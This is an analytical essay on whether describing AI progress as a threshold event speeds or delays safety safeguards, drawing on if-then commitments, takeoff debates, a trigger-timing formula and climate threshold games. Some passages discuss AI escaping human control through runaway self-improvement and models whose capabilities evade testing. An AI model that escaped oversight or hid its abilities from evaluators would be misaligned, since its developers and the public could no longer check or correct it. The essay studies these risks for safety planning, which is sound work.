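# How describing AI progress as a threshold event affects when safety measures are adopted

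## Two ways of describing AI progress

AI developers, researchers and regulators describe AI progress in two main ways. A threshold framing treats progress as leading to a definite point, such as the arrival of human-level AI, after which the situation is fundamentally different. A continuous framing treats it as a gradual rise in capability and impact, in which no single point is especially important. The framing matters for safety because every safeguard needs a starting date, and the two framings suggest different dates.

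Two hypothetical companies build the same kind of AI model. One has promised strict protection against theft and misuse "when AGI arrives" and runs light checks until then. The other has made no such promise but adds some protection with every model, such as a stronger filter or another week of testing. The first company's strict protection will come too late if nobody can agree that AGI has arrived, or if the protection takes a year to build. The second company risks letting its protection fall behind its models, because nothing in its approach requires it to make a large improvement at once.

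OpenAI has held both views. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, online by March 2025, the company wrote that it used to see AGI as a discontinuous moment and now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. On the old view, it could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is how it explained holding back GPT-2, an early language model. On the new view, a developer makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from it. So at OpenAI the threshold view went with early caution, the opposite of what the example of the two imaginary companies suggests.

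### The vocabulary

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A single program that could do legal research, keep accounts and fix software would be a fair example. Nobody has settled how wide the variety must be, and people now disagree about whether AGI already exists.

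Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, such as a system that could out-think the whole staff of a large research laboratory. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous before it matches all human capabilities, once it surpasses enough of them.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them, because this is easier to measure. His estimate was about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Much of the argument about takeoff concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research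 that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. For instance, a model might find a cheaper way to train models, and its makers might use that method to train a successor that finds an even cheaper one.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon, at which a company or law requires stronger safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as 10^26 operations, above which legal duties apply. A developer can work out the computation before training starts but has to test for the capability.

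An if-then commitment is a developer's promise tied to a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defined it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. In his main example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice that gives them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep such a model.

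Nobody can test for X directly, since the ideal experiment would have amateurs build a real weapon. Testers use easier tasks instead, and a model that fails those is presumably far from having the capability. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, in which the duty to have safeguards begins when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown it is present.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) calls a company's published set of such commitments a responsible scaling policy. The policy specifies what level of capability the developer can handle with its current protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. Karnofsky has a stake in these policies. He disclosed in *We're not ready* that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy, and has a financial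 interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

### From the intelligence explosion to gradual takeoff

The threshold description is the older of the two. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces it to a paper that Good, a British mathematician, published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

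Later writers added a tipping point. Everitt and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion that may begin once AI reaches a critical level of ability at improving itself. They also report objections from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked why the human level should be special and pointed out that growth can look explosive on one scale but ordinary on another, such as a logarithmic scale.

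The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could use its ideas to improve its own design, creating a feedback loop that human science lacks because it improves tools and theories but leaves the human brain unchanged. He expected an AI's progress to be flat below a certain threshold and explosive, or "FOOM", above it.

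Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system. It was well placed to pull ahead of everyone else if self-improving tools could carry a small group that far, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the team didn't pull ahead because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

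Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, restated the gradual case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that version would already transform the economy. He predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the present doubling time as about 25 years, so Christiano expected annual growth to rise from roughly 3% to roughly 19% before it reached 100%. "Slow" takeoff in this sense would still be faster than any growth on record, and Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

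Yudkowsky did not deny that every breakthrough has precursors. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano about the essay's argument, he granted that a nearly critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one, perhaps an hour before. But he argued that smooth inputs can have abrupt effects. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, while in the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

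The disagreement matters for safety planning because the speed of takeoff affects how much warning people get. If takeoff is gradual, developers can study systems slightly below human level, and governments can see what is coming. If it is sudden, the safety work has to be finished beforehand, without trial and error. Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the warning even if they got it. In the same exchange, he complained that although Covid unfolded fairly predictably, regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories.

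### A forecast, a way of talking and a rule

Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, also advocates capability thresholds for safety measures. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he praised Anthropic's policy of tying safeguards to capability levels and called concrete thresholds "by which concrete actions must be taken" important. He thought it more than 90% likely that the company's next threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe.

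The word "threshold" is used in three ways. It can be part of a forecast about the shape of AI progress, which may prove right or wrong. It can be part of how a company or politician talks about AI in public. It can also refer to a rule that starts a safety measure at a set point. Someone can therefore expect smooth progress and still support a threshold rule without contradiction. The risk of driving rises smoothly with speed, for example, and legislatures still set a specific speed limit. If anything, smooth progress makes a rule more necessary, because there is no obvious point at which to start the measure.

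Several developers forecast smooth progress while also setting capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AGI safety, according to the unofficial summary *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, assumes no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort grow continuously. The company's safety framework lists "critical capability levels" that call for stronger protection. On the page where OpenAI gave up the idea of an AGI moment, it kept its Preparedness Framework, which also ties safeguards to capability levels. Pachocki describes AI as growing steadily more intelligent with scale over many years, and wants such commitments to become widely mandated "safety bars" for continued development.

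Conversely, somebody who expects a sudden jump may put little trust in trigger rules, because the trigger might come too late to be useful, and may want heavy precautions immediately. A rule also need not depend on a capability threshold. Christiano, for example, suggested that governments might limit how fast the computation used for frontier models grows, to make the transition smoother for society.

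Forecasts of AI progress also invite confusion between continuity and speed. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, rightly treats the two separately. Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The meaning of "continuous" is unclear even among specialists. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), from the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, notes that forecasters typically use the word for progress that stays on the trendline of past data. Progress can therefore be continuous in this sense even when the trendline is steep. A reader who takes "continuous" to mean "slow enough to adapt to" is unknowingly adding a separate forecast about speed.

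Framing is the loosest of the three, and one organisation can shift between framings as the subject changes. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down for more careful study as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement. This question returns to describing progress by a landmark.

### Three claims about timing

Critics of threshold framing most often claim that it delays action, because people who are told that the decisive moment lies ahead put off safety measures until it comes. A case supports this claim if a measure took effect after the risk had appeared, work on it could have begun earlier, and the people responsible gave the uncrossed threshold as their reason for waiting. A delay alone is weak evidence, since cost or competition may explain it. The continuous framing can also cause delay. Zvi Mowshowitz's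 *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* argues that people who respond to exponential growth based only on the impacts they can already see will respond too late. It is therefore useful to compare cases of threshold framing with what people did about similar risks when nobody spoke of a threshold.

A second criticism of thresholds is that people will argue over their definitions. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points to early company policies with wording such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Vague wording does little harm while models fail the easy tests. Once they pass, whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on how people interpret the wording. Evidence for this criticism would be delays between the first serious report that a model had crossed a threshold and the start of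 the safeguard, caused by disputes over what the threshold meant rather than what the model could do. A dispute causes no delay if engineers are already building the safeguard while it continues.

One argument for threshold framing is that it focuses attention usefully. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years can work backwards to the staff and security it will need by then, and Karnofsky argues that people can agree on such a plan without agreeing on whether the danger is close. Evidence for this argument would be preparation that a company began before reaching the threshold and probably would not have undertaken without the threshold. A published threshold with no hiring, spending or engineering behind it would not count as evidence.

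Each test needs the same three dates: when the risk appeared, when work on the measure could have begun, and when the measure took effect, as opposed to when it was announced. Suppose that securing a model's weights takes twelve months, and that a model able to guide a novice weapon-builder first exists in January 2028. A developer that starts work in January 2027 finishes on time. A developer that waits for proof of the capability goes a year without the protection, unless it stops work on the model in the meantime. A developer can also follow a threshold rule and still finish on time if the rule includes a buffer, so that work starts when a test result shows the capability is about a year away.

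The date when the risk appeared is usually the hardest to establish. Karnofsky warned that as models improve, there will be a period when easy tests provide neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger. During that period, two careful observers can date the same risk many months apart, so one may consider a safeguard late while the other considers it early.

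## What theory says about thresholds and timing

A developer can safely wait for a threshold only if the threshold exists and somebody can detect it in time. Researchers disagree about whether AI progress has such a threshold. How early it must be detected depends partly on how fast capability grows and how long the safeguard takes to build, since both affect the latest safe date to start work.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

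In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its use quickly changed the war and then world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Capability changes the economy only after people develop products, retrain staff, reorganise workplaces and write new laws, which took decades with electricity, computing and the internet.

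Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could tell when AGI had arrived. Some definitions depend on AI's effect on the world, such as OpenAI's 2018 wording about systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". They call it a category error to test for this in a laboratory, because the answer depends on what people allow AI to do. For example, an AI cannot take over a medical researcher's job if society refuses to let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions depend on what happens inside a system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which researchers have found very hard to observe. The most common definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

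Because of these flaws, a safety rule tied to economic effects would start only after the effects had arrived. A rule tied to exam scores might start years too early, or might fail to cover a dangerous system that did badly on exams.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a critical point beyond which people cannot stay in control. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power, meaning what its surroundings let it change. They argue that people can decide how much power to give AI however capable it becomes, and they expect business incentives and regulation to favour human oversight.

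That argument is strongest for a system that its owner deploys deliberately, and weaker for misuse, because someone who steals a model's weights also decides what the model may do. Misuse also doesn't depend on AI spreading through the economy over decades, since it takes only one determined user with a capable model.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one kind of threshold. They accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and that it might have some abrupt effects, so they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that definitions of AGI do not track it. A system could count as AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself without counting as AGI. Their argument is therefore strong against using the arrival of AGI as a trigger, but weak against a trigger tied to one specific capability.

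### Smooth progress relative to inputs

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also doubt that there will be a sudden break, for more technical reasons. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they defend the company's assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. They don't assume that capabilities will rise smoothly over time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capabilities would then jump in that time even though they followed the usual trend relative to effort.

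Part of their evidence comes from the history of technology. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Researchers who searched extensively for sudden leaps in past technologies found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but they had to look at so many cases that they judged such leaps rare.

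In tests of language models, average scores across many tasks are fairly predictable. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using training runs that took a twentieth of the computation. But another study found errors of up to 20 points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in computation.

Scores on single tasks are more erratic, but most of the reported jumps are smaller than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance accuracy to more than 90% correct. Two of these were GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a reasoning task that researchers had picked because language models did badly on it. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, a bigger step than developers usually take from one model to the next.

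Some jumps come from the way people score tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from about 11% to about 60%. Shah and colleagues cite research that attributes most apparent jumps to this kind of scoring, but they don't find it entirely reassuring, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A novice following instructions for a weapon may get nothing from completing nine of ten steps correctly. Danger can increase fairly abruptly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument against Christiano.

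Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for continuous progress fairly strong. They admit that no theory rules out a jump, and they would have to rethink their approach if a new way of building AI replaced the present one.

### The case for a real threshold

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) places a threshold at the point where AI systems are as good at AI research as human researchers. He expects AI capability to grow out of control after that, and thinks governments should stop companies from crossing the threshold.

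Whether it would do so depends on how quickly research gets harder. Shah and colleagues use a growth model from economics to work this out. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then efficiency grows at the rate

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and growth explodes. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

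A runaway therefore requires the ratio λ/β to be above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated the ratio at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is probably below 1 there. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The equation leaves out the computation that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and any increase in the number of chips, which makes it look too slow. Shah and colleagues conclude that a runaway is plausible enough to plan for.

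There is some support for Aguirre's threshold, because the amount of human work limits progress as long as people do part of the research. Once AI does all of it, research effort grows along with AI itself. But companies hand over the work bit by bit, so AI may reach that point gradually, and it may be hard to tell how close that point is. Aguirre remarks in brackets that the runaway has arguably already begun.

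Aguirre's second argument is that building such AI would be irreversible, because people could not control AI that thinks far faster than they do and has every incentive to improve itself further. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, gives more ordinary reasons why it would be hard to turn back. A company that has spent heavily on a system will be under pressure to use it. Someone may leak or steal it. Once other developers have equally capable systems, withdrawing one achieves little. Aguirre therefore thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe.

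Progress can be smooth and still pass a point of no return. As a boat drifts towards a waterfall, the current strengthens steadily, but beyond some point the crew can't row back, and they may not notice anything special when they cross it. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to act early, but it doesn't give testers anything to look for.

Aguirre's third argument is that a clear line helps people coordinate, even if the line is arbitrary. He distinguishes developments that governments should prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful AI systems that they should manage. Institutions can use judgement about the systems they manage, but a prohibition needs precise definitions that rival countries can verify. AGI doesn't provide such a definition because, as he concedes, people will not all agree on whether it exists.

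He instead proposes limiting computation to 10^27 total operations behind any AI output and 10^20 operations per second for a running system. Developers can count operations, and only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore check compliance, which would be much harder if the limits depended on opinions of how intelligent a system was.

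Aguirre admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The proxy also gets worse with time. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a cap was set, a developer could stay within it and build a model that would originally have needed eight times the permitted computation. Aguirre expects governments to adjust the numbers, but each adjustment would reopen the negotiation that a clear limit was meant to settle.

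### The shape of progress up to late 2026

AI capability has risen fairly steadily, with one marked change of pace. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this feature have gained 6 points a year.

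A change of slope like this can upset a plan even without a sudden jump. Suppose an evaluator had decided that danger was 14 points away and assumed progress of 6 points a year. The evaluator would have expected to have 28 months to prepare but would have had only 12.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also provides some evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. It reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but finds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

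The following month, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the process runs without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI systems now help researchers design, tune and debug their successors and generate training data for them.

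The two statements can both be true. AI may help at every stage of research without speeding up the whole process much if a slower human stage still holds it up. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after several more releases, although frequent releases are weak evidence that capability is improving faster. Even so, self-improvement would be hard to use as a trigger, because a company that had promised stricter security "when recursive self-improvement begins" could cite the October report as a reason to wait, while its critics could cite the November interview as proof that it was late.

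### Where the trigger has to be

Even if nobody can identify a natural threshold, a developer can work out roughly where to put an artificial one. Suppose that danger begins at capability level D and that capability doubles every d months. The safeguard takes L months to build. The developer tests its models every t months, and the tests may understate true capability by a factor of e. The safeguard will be ready in time only if the trigger is no higher than

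D / (e × 2^((L + t)/d))

The formula works backwards from the start of danger. Engineers must start work L months before then. A model might pass the trigger the day after a test, and the developer wouldn't find out for another t months, so the trigger must be set at the capability level expected L + t months before the danger starts. That level is D halved once for every d months in that period. Tests may show only 1/e of a model's capability, so the trigger must also be divided by e.

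Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every 4 months, the safeguard takes 12 months, and tests come every 3 months and show half of true capability. Waiting for a test and then for the safeguard can take 15 months, or 3.75 doublings, during which capability grows by a factor of about 13.5. Doubling that to allow for the tests' underestimate gives 27, so the trigger can be no higher than about 1/27 of D.

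Capability can be measured by the longest project a model can complete, in hours of expert work. If danger begins with projects of 1,000 hours, the trigger is a project of about 37 hours. The model passes that level 19 months before danger, but tests don't detect this until 15 months before, when the model can actually complete projects of about 74 hours. If the developer last tested just before that point, it learns of the crossing 12 months before danger and has exactly enough time.

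If capability doubles every 2 months instead, the trigger falls to about 1/362 of D. Passing a new law and setting up a regulator to enforce it might take 24 months, and a safeguard that slow also needs a far lower trigger.

| Capability doubles every | Safeguard takes | Highest trigger that works | In the 1,000-hour example | Model passes it before danger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 1/27 of D | 37 hours | 19 months |
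| 2 months | 12 months | 1/362 of D | 2.8 hours | 17 months |
| 4 months | 24 months | 1/215 of D | 4.6 hours | 31 months |
| 2 months | 24 months | 1/23,170 of D | 2.6 minutes | 29 months |

Faster progress hardly changes the date on which work has to start, but it makes the best AI look weaker on that date. With a two-month doubling time, legislators who wanted to be ready for AI that could do 1,000 hours of expert work would have to begin when the best AI could do less than three minutes of it according to the tests, and few legislatures would regard that as a reason to act.

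A developer can raise the trigger for switching on a safeguard by building the safeguard beforehand. If switching it on then takes only one month, this second trigger can be as high as 1/4 of D. The developer could therefore start construction at 37 hours and switch the safeguard on at 250 hours. Pacing also helps, since a doubling time of 8 months would put the original trigger at about 1/7 of D.

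Willingness to stop makes a bigger difference. A developer that halts all progress as soon as a test reaches the trigger needs to allow only for the gap between tests and for test errors, so it can set the trigger at about 1/3.4 of D, or roughly 300 hours. If it sets the trigger there but doesn't stop, the safeguard may be up to a year late. An if-then commitment with a high trigger therefore depends heavily on the promise to delay, and even a company that keeps this promise stops only its own models.

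The factor e is probably the hardest of these numbers to know. Tests understate capability if users later find better ways to get work out of a model. Shah and colleagues note that such improvements are often cheap, and that one discovered outside the company could suddenly give the public abilities that had not passed safety testing. Tests of one model may also miss what many models can do together. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of agents with greater abilities than any single model. If tests understate capability by a factor of 8 and the developer has allowed for a factor of 2, the safeguard can be eight months late.

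### Acting before anyone can prove danger

A trigger that is early enough takes effect long before anyone can prove that a model is dangerous. In the first example, when the model's test result first reaches the trigger, the model can handle 74-hour projects, about 7% of the dangerous level, so someone who says it is harmless at that point will be right.

Developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause them, a problem Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Google DeepMind responds by forecasting when a model will reach a threshold and preparing on that schedule. This makes the forecast part of the safety measure, and people can dispute it as easily as they can dispute the threshold's definition.

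If the developer in the first example waited for proof, in the form of tests showing capability D itself, the model would already have reached twice that level and been dangerous for four months. The developer might need up to three more months to run the test and would then need a year to build the safeguard, so protection would arrive 16 to 19 months late.

Early triggers also have drawbacks, particularly when nobody knows how fast capability is growing. Suppose a developer sets the trigger at 1/362 of D because it fears that capability doubles every two months, but it actually doubles every four. The safeguard will be ready 15 to 18 months before it is useful, and users will have put up with unnecessary refusals and delays. If the developer instead assumes slower growth and sets the trigger at 1/27 of D, but capability doubles every two months, the safeguard will be 4.5 to 7.5 months late.

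The right trigger depends on how much worse it is to add protection too late than too early. Shops face the same problem when ordering stock, and the standard solution applies here. If a month without needed protection does nine times as much harm as a month of unnecessary protection, the developer should accept a one-in-ten chance of being late. For a catastrophic weapon, the ratio would be much higher, so the trigger should be lower. But if early triggers keep turning out to be unnecessary, the developer's staff may stop taking them seriously, and the calculation doesn't include this risk.

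### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes that capability doubles at regular intervals, but a sudden jump can make any trigger that depends on observed capability fail. Suppose the model in the first example is just below the trigger when a new training method makes it eight times as capable overnight. That is a year's normal progress, and it leaves three months before danger begins. The safeguard will be 9 to 12 months late, depending on when the next test takes place. A jump of about 13.5 times would take the model straight from below the trigger to D, and a promised pause would also come too late because the dangerous model would already exist.

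Developers can allow for jumps by lowering the trigger further. For an eightfold jump, they would have to set it at about 1/215 of D instead of 1/27. Shah and colleagues make the same point: less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, until adequate protection becomes impractical. They think developers can cope with surprises that are small, rare and confined to a narrow skill, because a model that improves sharply at one part of a task will probably still fail at another. A large jump across all skills would be a serious problem, but they consider it unlikely.

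I. J. Good thought warning might be short for a different reason. In a 1959 passage that Shah and colleagues quote, he guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so people would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. Today's models have been useful for years but cannot run AI research alone, so his guess was wrong about the period before self-improvement. It could still apply to a narrower ability that has little use until it is nearly complete.

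A trigger based on computation is less vulnerable to some of these surprises, because the developer can prepare for an unusually large training run without waiting for test results. But the developer gets no such warning when a better training method raises capability without more computation.

Trigger rules therefore work best when progress is gradual, but gradual progress offers no natural place to set a trigger. A developer must choose a number such as 1/27 and defend it against people who would prefer 1/20 or 1/50. If progress is abrupt, the threshold may be much easier to recognise, but a developer that waits until then will have no time left to build safety measures. The dramatic events in threshold framing, such as the arrival of AGI or the start of self-improvement, are therefore poor triggers even if they are real.

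### What the formula leaves out

The formula has a single danger level, D, but danger usually rises by degrees. A model may help a trained chemist before it can help a novice, and the danger level depends on other people's defences. Shah and colleagues describe using AI to quickly patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which would raise D for cyberattacks. Capability isn't a single number either. Halving and doubling are meaningful in the 1,000-hour example, but there is no obvious way to define 1/27 of the ability to deceive a tester.

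The formula also treats L, the time needed to build a safeguard, as fixed, but that time depends on what people do. A frightened government might pass a law in a month that it would otherwise debate for years. A company might leave a safeguard unfinished because a competitor has just released a better model. A developer that knows its trigger is still a long way off might use the time to hire security staff, or it might treat the distance as a reason to do nothing. Threshold framing would help if the developer hired staff and cause delay if it did nothing, but the formula gives the same result either way.

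The formula also leaves out time spent disputing test results. Suppose two companies publish the same trigger, at 1/27 of D. One starts work on the day a test result reaches it. The other first spends six months disputing whether the test was fair. If the tests gave both companies only the minimum warning, the first finishes just as danger begins. By the time the second finishes, its model's capability is nearly three times the level at which danger began.

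## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared disaster

Economists study how people respond to thresholds by having them play games for money. In a threshold public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to pay into a common pool. If the pool reaches a set amount, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise everyone loses heavily, including those who paid. Most of these experiments are about climate change, and the pool represents cuts in emissions. For AI, it could represent spending on safety or profits that companies give up by slowing down.

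### How a known threshold changes the incentives

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used groups of ten players. Each player had €11 to spend on up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, plus a separate €20 so that nobody ended up owing money. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

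Without the €15 loss, a selfish player would buy nothing, since even a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer. But suppose the loss applies and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, for a total of 135. If the tenth player also buys 15, ten cheap and five expensive, they cost €6, return €0.75 and prevent the €15 loss. The player ends up €9.75 better off than by buying none. Each player therefore does best by contributing if they expect the others to do their share. A player who expects the others to buy nothing does best by buying nothing too, because nobody can reach 150 alone.

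Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and nobody finds out where it is until everyone has paid. The group does best by buying all 200 chips, which removes the risk. But if the other nine players buy 20 each, the tenth can save €10 by not buying the expensive chips. This raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average, plus €0.50 in lost chip payments, so the player comes out €8 ahead.

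The other nine can make the same calculation. If all ten leave out their expensive chips, the group has only 100 chips and disaster is virtually certain. The cheap chips are then a waste of money too, so purely selfish players would buy nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by holding back but all lose if everyone does so.

### Uncertain damage and uncertain thresholds

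Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 400 students in Germany, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. The threshold was either 150 or an unknown number from 100 to 200, and the damage was either €15 or an unknown amount from €10 to €20. Before paying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total paid | Groups that avoided disaster |
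|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 chips | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the damage | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Location of the threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage did no harm, presumably because even the smallest possible loss was worth avoiding. Groups that didn't know the threshold set higher targets and then paid less than half of what they had proposed. Sixteen of those 20 groups had no chance of avoiding disaster, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance.

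When players knew the threshold, 98% of them paid at least what they had pledged. Both failures with a known threshold happened because one player paid far less than promised. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players broke their pledges. Questionnaire answers suggest that many used their proposals to get others to pay, and that some thought a target below 200 would be more believable. An ambitious joint target is therefore weak evidence that a group will act, at least when nobody knows how much action is enough.

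### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg's theory also predicts how precisely players must know the threshold. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. Buying it pays only if

w ≤ X / (c − b)

where X is the loss from disaster, c the price of an expensive chip and b its return to each player. With these prices, the dividing line is a range about 15.8 chips wide.

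*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested ranges on both sides of that line, again with ten groups of ten players for each range.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who paid at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
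| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping, whereas every group in the 140-to-160 game suffered the disaster. Widening the range by ten chips was enough to cause this difference. How wide the range can get before cooperation fails depends on the stakes, however. If the disaster cost each player €150, the limit would be about 158 chips, and in theory even the 100-to-200 groups could cooperate.

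A third paper, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), comes closer to comparing the threshold and continuous descriptions of a danger. It added a version with no threshold, in which each chip brought a small benefit. Groups bought an average of 49 chips in that version, 77 with the uncertain threshold and 151 with the known one. Even the uncertain threshold raised contributions by more than half, though not by enough to prevent disaster.

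That result gives only limited support to threshold framing. Players with a threshold also faced a €15 loss that the others did not, so they may have paid more simply because they had more to lose. To test the framing alone, an experimenter would have to keep the danger the same and change only the description. The three papers' figures for the known threshold and the 100-to-200 range also match, so the papers apparently report the same groups and are not fully independent evidence.

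### Warnings that arrive during the game

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players paid once and could not learn more about the threshold beforehand. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a longer game in which groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. The threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240, but halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

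Of the groups warned that the threshold was between $108 and $132, 70% paid at least $120, the middle of the range, compared with 30% of groups that got no warning. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, raised the figure only to 40%. There were just ten groups of each kind, so even the gap between 70% and 30% could be due to chance.

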